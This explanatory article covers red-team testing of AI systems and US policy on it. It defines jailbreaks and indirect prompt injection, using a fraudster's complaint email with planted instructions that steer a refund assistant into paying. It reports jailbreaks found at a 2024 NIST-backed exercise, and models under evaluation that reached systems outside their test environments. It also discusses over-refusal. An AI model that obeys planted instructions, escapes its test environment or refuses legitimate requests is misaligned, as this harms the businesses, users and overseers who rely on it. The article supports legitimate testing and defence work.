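# Red-team testing of AI systems: emulating an adversary, fixing what is found, and what official guidance asks

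## What red-team testing is

In red-team testing, a system's owner authorises a group of people, the red team, to look for weaknesses by attacking the system as a real adversary would. The owner then repairs the weaknesses they exploit before someone hostile finds them. Armies used the method first, and computer security specialists later adopted it. Since 2023, AI companies and governments have relied on it heavily to test AI systems, though they do not always mean the same thing by the term.

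### From war games to AI

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to *Kriegsspiel* ("war game"), a tabletop simulation adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teams, traces it instead to the Soviet Red Army, whose likely moves American war-gamers tried to work out in the 1960s (interview in The Parallax, *Why cybersecurity's future may be in the hands of the devil's advocate*). Both accounts can be true if the colour came from the Prussian game and the name "red team" from the Americans. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) also dates the US military's formal use of the term to the 1960s.

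The method had spread to computers by 1971, when, according to The CyberWire, the US Air Force hired James Anderson to run "tiger teams", groups of authorised attackers, against Multics, an operating system that preceded Unix. The National Security Agency used red teams for classified systems in the 1980s, Majumdar and colleagues write, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001 the practice spread through the US government. By then testers were also trying to get into buildings and deceiving staff by phone and email.

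The AI field adopted red teaming late. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red-team exercises for AI-assisted hacking and for attacks on machine-learning models. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term still, unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

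### What the cybersecurity definition requires

The US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a *red team* in its glossary of security terms as an organised group with permission to "emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities" in order to test an organisation's security. The group aims to improve that security by showing what successful attacks lead to and "what works for the defenders", known as the blue team. NIST warns that its glossary entries are not "official" or "preferred" definitions, but this one is still the best place to start because each part of it rules something out.

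For example, an online shop might run a customer-service assistant built on a large language model, a network trained on text to produce text. The assistant chats with customers, reads their emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. A fraudster would like it to refund goods that nobody returned.

Authorisation separates the red team from the fraudster, since both may do exactly the same things. The shop and the team agree on written rules of engagement, which set out what the team may do, to which systems, at what times, and when it must stop. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of controls for government systems, calls for all parties to agree to such rules before penetration testing starts. Clients can still undermine a test they have authorised. Zenko describes some who set the scope so narrowly that the test is pointless,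 and others who tip off staff, so that new monitoring equipment and stern warnings about suspicious email appear just before the attack.

Adversary emulation means copying the goals, resources and methods of a particular kind of attacker. Testers start with the attacker's goal. The red team at Sandia, a US national laboratory, asks executives about their "worst nightmares" to work out what they most want protected, according to Sandia's *Keep telling yourself*. The methods depend on which attacker the testers are copying. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, used public reports about known hacking groups to write plans for imitating them. In MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans*, testers keep to a group's known techniques but have some freedom in how they carry them out.

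Emulating an adversary also limits what a red team does. Zenko spent time with testers who had to "deskill themselves" because clients complained that the attackers they faced every day were much cruder. Sandia's team, with terrorists in mind, assumes that the enemy can learn how the system is designed. Either choice can be reasonable, depending on the adversary. The shop's most likely attacker has an email account and a few hours to spare, so a test that began with a copy of the shop's source code would emulate a different adversary.

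Under the definition, the team must also demonstrate impact. For example, it has to get a refund paid into an account set up for the test and show how, rather than just note that the assistant seems gullible. It also has to tell the defenders about its attacks, including those that failed. Sandia's testers tell clients where and when they attacked and how long the defences held. In some exercises, the blue team defends against the attack as it happens. In NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, it does so over a significant period and in realistic working conditions.

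### Scans, penetration tests, benchmarks and audits

Several other kinds of test resemble red teaming, and vendors mix up the names. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes a widely used list of security measures, distinguishes them in CIS Control 18. Vulnerability testing only checks for known weaknesses. For example, a scanning program might report that the server behind the shop's assistant runs outdated software. A penetration test also exploits the weakness to find out how far an intruder could get, perhaps from that server into the customer database. According to NIST's *penetration testing* entry, most penetration tests look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any one of them.

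A red team exploits weaknesses too, but it starts from an adversary and a goal. If the fraudster can get paid by writing a persuasive email, a team emulating the fraudster may never touch the outdated server. It may also phone an employee and ask for the refund. In NIST's controls catalogue, red-team exercises cover the organisation's business functions and people as well as its machines, under conditions close to real ones, whereas a penetration test may be done mainly in a laboratory.

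These distinctions are not firm. NIST's glossary also describes penetration testers as mounting real attacks on real systems, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* cites a usage in which red teaming means mapping possible weaknesses from an attacker's point of view, while penetration testers carry out the attacks. Anyone who buys a test or reads a report of one should rely on the description of the work, not its label.

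A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a rule for scoring the answers. The shop could send its assistant the same 500 suspicious messages before each release and count the mistakes. That makes versions easy to compare, but a fixed list cannot adapt when the assistant refuses, as a person would. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) report that a tool that generates test cases automatically exposed substantially more unsafe behaviour than static sets did. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that automation also blurs the distinction between red-team testing and benchmarking. If a program writes a thousand attack emails and the shop replays them unchanged every month, the shop is running a benchmark.

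An audit compares a system, or the organisation that runs it, with stated requirements. An auditor would ask whether the shop keeps logs of refunds, who is responsible for them, and whether anyone has tested the assistant. The auditor doesn't need to attack the system, but might use the red team's report as part of the evidence.

### The model, the system and the ways in

The model in the shop's assistant is the trained network, which the shop probably rents from an AI company. The system is everything that runs when a customer writes: the model, its standing instructions (the system prompt), the connection to the mailbox, the order database, the refund tool and any filters. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes most AI systems this way, as one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and adds that attackers will break whichever layer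 is weakest.

If the refund tool never checks that an order belongs to the person claiming the money, the fraudster can quote a stranger's order number and the assistant will pay, even though no one has tricked the model. If the model is easy to fool but the tool sends every refund above $50 to a human clerk, the fraudster can trick the model and still get very little money. Sinha and colleagues make the general point that parts that are safe on their own can combine into a vulnerable system, and that a secure system can contain insecure parts if the right controls surround them.

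A safeguard is anything meant to prevent harmful behaviour or misuse. Examples include the clerk's approval, a filter on incoming messages, and training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a customer might persuade a chat assistant to write threats against a neighbour, even though the developer trained the model to refuse such requests. A jailbreak that works across many different requests is called a universal jailbreak and is far more useful to an attacker.

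In prompt injection, also called agent hijacking, an attacker puts hostile instructions in material that the system reads while working. The fraudster sends the shop an ordinary-looking complaint containing a passage addressed to the assistant. When the assistant goes through the shop's mailbox, it may treat that passage as an instruction and send money to the fraudster's account. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls this *indirect* prompt injection. Direct prompt injection comes from the user, who types instructions meant to override the system prompt.

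The underlying problem is that a language model receives both instructions and data as text, and nothing in the text reliably separates the shop's instructions from a customer's email. NIST compares this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text from a web form as if it were a command. The problem is worse with agents, which are programs that take their own actions towards a goal. An agent's output triggers a tool, and the tool's result returns to the model as input, so a hostile sentence that enters at one step can steer every later step.

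### Two things called AI red teaming

NIST defines red teaming separately for AI. Its taxonomy describes it as "a structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods", to find flaws in an AI system, including undesirable behaviour and risks of misuse. The wording closely follows the US executive order of October 2023. The word "often" makes the adversary optional, and the definition leaves out the authorisation and the defenders.

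The looser wording reflects what red teams do in practice. Some emulate an attacker against an AI system, as in the shop's case, where success means a stolen refund or a leaked customer file. Others search a model for harmful outputs or dangerous abilities. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that the term increasingly covers provoking a model into undesired or incorrect answers. Testers doing this don't have to emulate an attacker. They may, for example, look for cruel replies that the assistant could give to a distressed customer writing in good faith.

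AI red teams also need different expertise from traditional cyber red teams. Sinha and colleagues observe that traditional teams focus mainly on financial and reputational harm to the organisation that hired them, while AI systems can hurt both their users and other people. They advise bringing in psychologists or sociologists when a test covers psychological harm, and chemists or virologists when it covers help with making weapons. They also want protection for testers, who may spend their days reading disturbing material. Some tests check whether the model itself acts against its developers' intentions, which Sinha and colleagues liken to an insider threat.

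Emulating an adversary and looking for dangerous outputs overlap when the attacker wants the output itself. NIST's taxonomy lists four goals for attacks on generative AI: disrupting the service, making it work for the attacker, extracting private information, and enabling misuse, which means getting around the owner's limits on the system's use. A team that plays someone trying to jailbreak a model to learn how to poison a person is doing both activities.

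Researchers disagree about what counts as red teaming. Sinha and colleagues define it by adversary emulation, so in their view a team that attacks only the model, or only the software around it, is not emulating an adversary. Majumdar and colleagues also complain that AI red teams focus too narrowly on models, but they do not want the practice to be strictly adversarial. They see it as an exercise in critical thinking that should begin before anyone builds anything, with questions such as whether the job needs AI at all. *Organization Matters* (2025) finds that in practice red teaming also overlaps with algorithm auditing and content moderation.

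Results from red-teaming a model do not carry over to the product built on it, or the other way around. A model that refuses every abusive request in the laboratory may still be connected to a refund tool that pays anyone who asks. Likewise, showing that a shop's refund system is secure does not show whether its model would help someone poison another person. A company's announcement that it has red-teamed its AI therefore means little until it is clear whether it tested the model or the product.

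### From plan to disclosure

A full test of the refund assistant has six steps: plan, attack, measure, fix, retest and disclose. In planning, the shop and the red team agree on the rules of engagement and write a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what access they have and how much effort they can put in. The team then attacks and records each weakness as a finding, with enough evidence for someone else to reproduce it.

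Measuring the findings helps the shop act on them. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach their stated goal. If 12 of 200 fraudulent emails end in a payment, the rate is 6%. The rate can change from one session to the next, as Srivastava and colleagues warn, so one run is only weak evidence.

A fix is either a patch or a mitigation. A patch removes a weakness, for example by making the refund tool check who placed the order. A mitigation makes a weakness harder to exploit or less harmful, for example by filtering out most planted instructions. AI systems need many mitigations because many of their best-known weaknesses have no known patch.

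The retest begins with the old attacks, but stopping only those does not prove much about a fix. The team also needs adaptive attacks, which it designs with knowledge of the new defence and revises as they fail. It should also check for over-refusal, which is the blocking of harmless requests, since a filter that turns away honest customers causes a different harm. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming "merely a performative exercise" unless someone tracks the findings, repairs them and verifies the repairs. A good result does not last, so the tests need repeating. CIS wants penetration tests at least once a year, and Srivastava and colleagues want red teams back whenever the application changes structurally, which for the shop could mean a new model or a new tool.

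If the weakness lies in the model the shop rents, other companies that rent it may have the same problem, and only the developer can repair the model. Coordinated disclosure means first telling those who can fix a weakness, then telling the public after an agreed time. Sinha and colleagues expect that time to be longer, and more parties to be involved, when nobody knows how to patch the weakness.

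## What US guidance was expected to say, and what was published

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) defined "AI red-teaming", gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for it, and called for the developers of the most powerful models to report their test results. By the time President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, NIST had published two drafts on managing the misuse of powerful models. Red-team testing is only one part of that work.

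### What the order required

Section 4.1(a)(ii) required the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, to establish guidelines within 270 days, by 26 July 2024, "including appropriate procedures and processes", that would let AI developers run red-team tests. The guidelines were for developers in general, except those working on national security systems, and especially for developers of *dual-use foundation models*. The order defines these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well (or would after easy modification) at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automating powerful cyberattacks. Models that could perform such tasks still met the definition if their developers had added safeguards, such as training them to refuse.

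Section 4.2 also gave the Secretary 90 days to require reports from companies building such models, under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence. The companies would report how their models performed in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST" and what they had done about the results, such as "mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests". Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

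The reporting duty was therefore due to start about six months before the guidance existed. Until then, companies were to report the results of any red-team tests they had run on four subjects: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests had no results to report. NIST's guidelines would be voluntary, but section 4.2 also made them the basis for compulsory reports, so their definition of a red-team test would affect what companies had to report.

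### A definition without an adversary

The order defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", including "harmful or discriminatory outputs", unforeseen behaviour, limitations, and risks of misuse. The testers often work in a controlled environment and with the system's developers. Dedicated red teams using adversarial methods do the work "most often", so the definition doesn't require an adversarial approach, and neither does NIST's later one.

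The order's definition is much wider than NIST's security definition. Suppose a tester sends an online shop's refund assistant the same complaint under fifty different names and finds that it grants refunds less readily when the name suggests certain ethnic groups. This exercise fits the order's definition because it has found a discriminatory output, but it doesn't fit NIST's because the tester hasn't emulated an attacker. The order also describes testing in a controlled environment with the developers' help, whereas NIST's security catalogue calls for red-team exercises in near-real conditions.

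Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law concluded that the order used "red teaming" to cover many kinds of test, arguably including penetration tests, automated scans and bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses. They warned agencies against conflating these tests, since each has its own method. If a quick scan and a month of determined attack both count as red teaming, a company can do the scan and report that it has red-teamed its model.

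Geiger and Chopra also pointed to a legal gap. US law gives some protection to people who break into systems in good faith to find security flaws, including an exemption from copyright law's ban on getting around technical locks. They could not tell whether the same protection covers someone who provokes a chatbot into discriminatory answers, since such answers are not strictly a security flaw. The order encouraged such tests, but they complained that it left out independent researchers.

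### What respondents asked NIST for

In December 2023, NIST (2023) asked the public for advice by 2 February 2024. Its request listed twelve topics on red teaming, including the best make-up of a team, the order of steps in an exercise, the documents it should produce, whether small organisations could afford one, and whether to test models, systems or deployments. None covered how to fix the problems a team finds or how to check the fixes.

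*Security group weighs in on testing, red-teaming aspects of NIST role* (Mitchell, 2024) reports that the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that promotes security research and vulnerability disclosure, emphasised the distinction between security and non-security testing in its comments to NIST. The council also told NIST that testing should be only one component of a programme that includes risk assessment, vulnerability management and incident response plans.

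The distinction is useful in the shop example because the two problems need different handling. Security staff know how to deal with the vulnerability behind a stolen refund, while unequal treatment of customers calls for different experts and evidence, and probably a different repair. The distinction is harder to apply to jailbreaks, which can defeat a security control and produce a harmful output at once.

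The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank concerned with the most advanced models, proposed sorting tests by method. In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) asked NIST to define and distinguish the activities that people were calling red teaming. They described four: stress tests by a developer's own staff, stress tests by hired outside experts, mass competitions, and *adversary simulation*, which is much the same as adversary emulation. They considered the last the closest to red teaming in cybersecurity.

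Ee and colleagues wanted NIST to recommend red-teaming for the most serious kinds of misuse, with testers emulating well-resourced, persistent and highly motivated adversaries. Their example was an exercise at RAND, a research organisation, in which 14 cells, each with three researchers, planned biological attacks. Some cells had a language model and others had only the internet. Eight specialists in security and biology then assessed the plans. The internet-only cells served as a control group, so the organisers could estimate how much a model added to what an attacker could already do. Because such an exercise is expensive, Ee and colleagues suggested reserving it for threats that could plausibly end in catastrophe. They also wanted guidance on threat modelling, which they called essential for deciding what to test first.

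Their other main request was for better support for outside testers. They argued that a company's ordinary commercial interface may not reveal enough for a sound assessment, so developers should offer "research APIs", controlled connections that let outsiders do things such as retrain a model or compare several versions of it. Outsiders should also have the authority to decide the methods and scope of their tests, they said, and NIST should set minimum standards for the time, money and computing power they get. Because an evaluator who relies on the developer for resources is less independent, Ee and colleagues suggested public funding as one solution. They also advised NIST to specify what an evaluation for dangerous capabilities should establish but leave the techniques open, because rigid methods may soon be obsolete. That advice does not fit easily with an order that asked for "procedures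 and processes".

In February 2024, Carnegie Mellon University held a workshop where people from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several universities discussed what the guidelines should contain. In the resulting white paper, *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the computer scientist Hoda Heidari reports on six recent red-teaming exercises in the tech industry. Their threat models were often as broad as "harmful" behaviour or risks to national security. Heidari warns that vague targets could draw testers to whatever risks are easiest to explore. Some companies ran one round of tests, while others ran several, using early results to guide later ones. Some published examples of their findings, while others judged them too sensitive. The companies often did not give the specifics of their mitigations, or did not evaluate them.

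Heidari proposed a list of questions for every exercise. Before it starts, the organisers should state whether they are testing a model or a whole system, which version and with which safeguards, against what threat model, who is on the team and why, and what would count as success. During the exercise, they should record the testers' instructions, tools, access, time and computing power, and consider whether a real adversary would have similar resources. Afterwards, they should decide who may see and verify the report, whether the exercise met its criteria for success, and whether a blue team will follow up with measures against the risks found.

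Answering Heidari's questions largely avoids the dispute over names, because a company that does so tells the reader what it did, whatever it calls the exercise. Heidari's proposal was also the only one of these three to include follow-up on the findings in the description of a test. Workshop participants agreed that testers should attack the broader system as well as the model, and some wanted a public body to take reports of AI problems, as emergency response teams do for computer vulnerabilities.

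CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that when testing whether a model might help with weapons, subject experts can judge whether the user's own expertise makes the difference between a dangerous use and a harmless one. It added that in fields such as nuclear security, the necessary knowledge may be classified or held mostly inside the federal government, so private developers could not follow guidelines for such tests without the government's help.

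### The documents of July 2024

The Commerce Department announced five products on the day of the deadline, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), lists three of them as final guidance documents. The best known is the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), which applies NIST's general framework for managing AI risk to twelve risks of generative AI, including privacy and harmful bias. Another extends NIST's framework for secure software development to generative AI and dual-use models. The order had called for each of these two documents in its own clause, separate from its instruction on red teaming.

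For the red-teaming instruction itself, NIST listed different work on its website. The main item was the first draft of AI 800-1, written by the AI Safety Institute, a new unit inside NIST. NIST also listed Dioptra, free software for measuring how much certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance, and ARIA, a programme launched in May 2024 to test AI applications and their effects on people. NIST met the deadline with this work, but still described the red-teaming guidelines on its website as under development.

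The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), quotes the order's red-teaming instruction as part of its basis but covers only deliberate misuse. It mentions weapons, cyberattacks, deception, child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without their consent. It leaves bias, discrimination and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) to other NIST documents and to a White House paper on AI and civil rights. Anyone who wants to test whether the refund assistant discriminates would need other guidance, even though the order's definition of red teaming expressly covered that test.

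The draft sets seven objectives, from anticipating misuse to being open about how a company manages it. Under the first, developers keep a list of *threat profiles*, each naming a dangerous capability, the kind of people who might use it, and the task they could carry out. One profile might pair a model's skill at finding software flaws with a small criminal gang that wants to shut down a hospital. For each profile, the developer estimates how much the model would help those people compared with the other tools available to them, and sets a level of risk it would refuse to accept. This is close to the threat modelling IAPS had asked for.

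IAPS got less of what it wanted on adversary simulation. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists emulating attackers as one of seven key challenges, because real attackers may have more time, equipment or expertise than the testers. Fully realistic emulation may also be dangerous or unethical, for example if it means making a volatile substance. These are good reasons for caution, but they don't rule out exercises like RAND's, which stopped at written plans. The draft also suggests that developers consider consulting external experts when they draw up threat profiles, and perhaps let them experiment freely with the model, which is much weaker than the guaranteed independence IAPS had proposed.

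The objectives in NIST's draft cover repair. Developers should make sure that they have managed misuse risk before they deploy a model, and should collect and respond to information about misuse afterwards. An appendix gives examples of safeguards. The draft says that the field lacks effective techniques for checking whether safeguards work under real-world conditions, which meant that nobody yet had a dependable test to show that a fix would hold.

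The draft concentrates on companies that build foundation models from scratch. It encourages "downstream" deployers, which pay to use another company's model, to share information and add suitable mitigations, but otherwise mostly leaves them out.

### CISA's case for ordinary software testing

In 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US infrastructure from attack, published a different view of where red teaming belongs. *AI Red Teaming*, an article by Spring and Bawa for the agency, defines the practice as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". It treats red teaming as one part of AI testing and evaluation, which is itself part of software testing, a field with more than forty years of experience. Spring and Bawa argue that companies that set up a separate process for AI would waste time and money reinventing existing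 methods.

They dispute three supposed differences between AI and other software. They argue that safety is an old concern, citing the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software had a timing error that was hard to reproduce and led to several deaths in the 1980s. They point out that other software also needs tests of reliability in unfamiliar situations, since automatic brakes must cope with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians. They also say that ordinary programs can behave unpredictably, since changing one or a few bytes in the data sent to a popular web server once let an attacker take control of the machine.

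These examples show that software testers have met such problems before, but they are weaker evidence that the same methods will work for AI. Once engineers had traced the Therac-25's fault, they could in principle correct the code that caused it, whereas nobody can point to the lines of a language model that make it obey an instruction hidden in an email. Spring and Bawa also cite a theorem showing that no general method can prove non-trivial properties of every program, but that limits what can be proved about software and does not make software random. They accept that AI needs new tools and benchmarks. Their claim is about strategy and organisation, where it is sensible advice for the shop, because its refund tool is ordinary software and needs ordinary tests.

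CISA's definition did not bring the agreement respondents had asked for. It combines safety and security, which the Hacking Policy Council wanted to separate. It requires a third party, so it excludes tests by a developer's own staff, which the order allowed and IAPS counted as one of the four main kinds. The article does not explain how to fix or retest what testers find.

### The second draft and the end of the order

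In January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute published a revised version of AI 800-1 after comments from more than 70 experts, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The revised document, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), is still mainly for developers of foundation models. The most relevant change for the shop was a separate section for the rest of the supply chain. Under that section, companies that build products on someone else's model should start from the information the model's developer shares, and pay particular attention to mitigating misuse before release and monitoring for it afterwards.

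The revised draft asks developers to consider *marginal risk*, meaning the additional or novel risk that a model introduces. New appendices apply the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse and to cyberattacks, and another describes the features of a good measurement task. The draft also gives more attention to independent evaluators, saying that a community of them helps to hold developers to account. The objective of "managing" misuse risk before deployment has been reworded to mitigating it. The draft is also blunter about safeguards, calling them "underdeveloped and brittle" because a model trained to refuse a harmful request will often comply if someone rephrases it.

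CDT (2025), a civil liberties organisation, called the new version "a marked improvement". IAPS had wanted a deeper change and, in its comments on the first draft, proposed rearranging the objectives to follow a model's life cycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The new version kept the seven objectives and added a diagram showing where each belongs in that cycle.

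The public had until 15 March 2025 to comment on the second draft, but a new executive order rescinded the earlier order on 20 January, as the Future of Life Institute's *Engaging with AI Executive Orders* records. The draft did not depend on the rescinded order alone, because it also cited a law on AI research and a presidential memorandum of October 2024. The reporting duty was more vulnerable, because the rescinded order had created it. NIST's red-teaming guidance was not yet final when the order that was to make it the basis for compulsory reports was rescinded.

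### A public exercise and its missing report

While the institute was revising its draft, NIST also backed red-team tests by members of the public. In August 2024, it joined Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises AI tests, in recruiting people to look for flaws in office software that used generative AI. According to Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024), anyone in the United States could enter the online round, and the best participants would advance to an event in Arlington, Virginia.

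*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), written partly by people from Humane Intelligence, reports that 457 participants enrolled online for a round of testing that was part of the pilot for NIST's ARIA programme. Testers tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel assistant invent facts, and a television guide reveal the endings of shows.

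The tasks sound trivial because NIST chose them as safe substitutes for more serious ones. In NIST's report on the pilot, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) say that five organisations submitted seven applications. They explain that the television spoilers stand in for private or dangerous information, and the recipes for risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. An application also broke the rules if it withheld information it was allowed to give (over-refusal).

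NIST tested the applications with fixed prompts, red teamers, and ordinary users. People then read 508 of the resulting conversations and judged whether the application had broken its rules. Before NIST calibrated the judgements, the readers could not tell in 111 of 741 judgements, about 15%. In the calibrated set, they found 49 violations and 218 conversations without one. These figures are not an attack success rate, because the published counts do not separate the red teamers from the other testers.

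NIST also published example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. The travel assistant scored 0.72 with fixed prompts and 2.88 with red teamers, as one would expect if human attackers find more problems. But the meal planner scored higher with fixed prompts (6.30) than with red teamers (3.39). These are single examples from a pilot, and NIST warns against comparing one application with another. Still, they give some reason to run both kinds of test. NIST has since turned the approach into a planning manual, published in September 2026.

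The event in Arlington was closer to a red-team test of real products. Kennedy and colleagues say it took place on 24–26 October 2024, at a conference on machine learning in security, with testers drawn from the 30 highest scorers of the online round. They worked in two teams on products from four owners. They also had to judge whether AI 600-1, published three months earlier, was useful as a framework for red teaming, which gave NIST a chance to learn how its guidance worked for the people meant to use it.

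The results were not published. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, relaying a *Wired* story, reports that around 40 participants found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards. The targets included Meta's Llama model and a tool for generating video avatars. By asking in languages other than English, testers got Llama to share information about joining terrorist groups. They also got other products to disclose personal data or help with cyberattacks. Some of the risk categories in AI 600-1 reportedly proved too vague to use.

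A participant confirms in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the team's report never appeared, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025. The reason is less certain. People familiar with the matter told *Wired* that officials withheld the report to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been very difficult under President Biden, which suggests the change of government may not be the only reason. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment. Kennedy and colleagues do not name the government partner for the Arlington event.

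Without the report, the figure of 139 is hard to interpret, because readers don't know how many attempts the testers made, how serious the weaknesses were, or how many were variations on the same trick. The Decoder notes that company representatives attended, so the companies may well have learned what was wrong with their products. But people outside those companies cannot reproduce the attacks, check whether anyone fixed the weaknesses, or find out which parts of AI 600-1 needed rewriting.

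### Expectations and results

The table compares what the order and the respondents asked for with what the government had published when the order ended on 20 January 2025.

| Expectation | Who asked | What had appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for red-team tests within 270 days | Biden administration | Two drafts of AI 800-1, the first on the day of the deadline. Both covered managing misuse, with no final version. |
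| Places and tools for testing | Biden administration, CSET | The Dioptra software and the ARIA pilot. |
| Compulsory reports of red-team results, based on NIST's guidance | Biden administration | The duty lost its basis with the order, before NIST had finished the guidance. |
| Tests for harmful or discriminatory outputs | Biden administration | AI 600-1 covered harmful bias as a risk. The first AI 800-1 draft excluded bias and discrimination. |
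| Separate treatment of security and non-security tests | Hacking Policy Council | Partial. AI 800-1 separated deliberate misuse from other risks, while CISA's definition combined safety and security. |
| Agreed definitions of the kinds of red teaming | Ee and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University | No agreement. CISA required a third party and the order did not. |
| Guidance on threat modelling | Ee and colleagues | Yes, in draft, as threat profiles. |
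| Simulation of persistent, well-resourced adversaries | Ee and colleagues | Both drafts listed accurate emulation of attackers as a key challenge. |
| Real access and independence for outside testers | Ee and colleagues | Partial. The first draft suggested possible access for outside experts, and the second encouraged a community of independent evaluators. |
| Instructions for fixing and retesting findings | Carnegie Mellon University asked for plans to mitigate the risks found | Partial on fixing: both drafts made managing or mitigating misuse before release an objective and gave example methods. On retesting, both warned that methods for evaluating safeguards were immature. CISA's article gave no instructions for either. |

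## What official guidance asks for now

As of December 2026, European Union law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to run adversarial tests on them. US federal law has no such requirement. Federal agencies offer voluntary testing and guidance, much of it still in draft, and six large companies have promised the White House to check their own safeguards. California requires the biggest developers to publish safety plans and follow them, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. Almost none of this binds the online shop, which rents its model from a developer, but some of the advice is useful to it.

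Since September 2026, US agencies have had to call AI "super intelligence", or SI. The term covers all AI and implies no level of ability, so an "SI system" in a federal document may be an ordinary chatbot.

### Early access for the US government

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release. According to *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to "trusted partners", and may help choose those partners. The order expressly does not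 authorise compulsory licences or approvals.

The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Thirty days is short for a full red-team test, in which the developer fixes what the testers find and lets them attack again. The order does not require the developer to do either. Because the benchmarking is classified, a company's own red team is also unlikely to be able to run the same tests beforehand. Cooley contrasts this with the EU, which publishes its criteria for classifying AI.

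A separate provision of the order covers repair by setting up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Through it, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can voluntarily work with the government to find and confirm weaknesses, decide which to fix first and distribute patches. The clearinghouse suits ordinary software flaws better than a model's tendency to follow planted instructions, which has no known patch. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers, which gives red teams that attack with agents another reason to get written permission.

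Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the White House executive order. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, called it a step in the right direction but added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (*FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, 2026).

NIST's AI testing centre has its own voluntary agreements with developers. Formerly the AI Safety Institute, it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and had been renamed again, to CAISSI, by October 2026. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, gave it access to major new models before and after release. In its AI Action Plan, the administration later directed the centre to work with leading American developers. The centre can test some models without an agreement. NIST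 lists evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two Chinese models that anyone can download.

The centre also has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to support AI evaluation during procurement. Such evaluation may be a stronger incentive than a voluntary test, because a buyer can refuse a product that does badly.

### The White House Accord

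On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is two pages of commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones. Three of the six companies had recently disclosed that models under evaluation had reached systems outside their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects those incidents with the accord's call for companies to ensure their models do not hack other systems in unintended ways.

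The accord has four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company remedies the issues it identifies.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
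4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company remedies identified issues.

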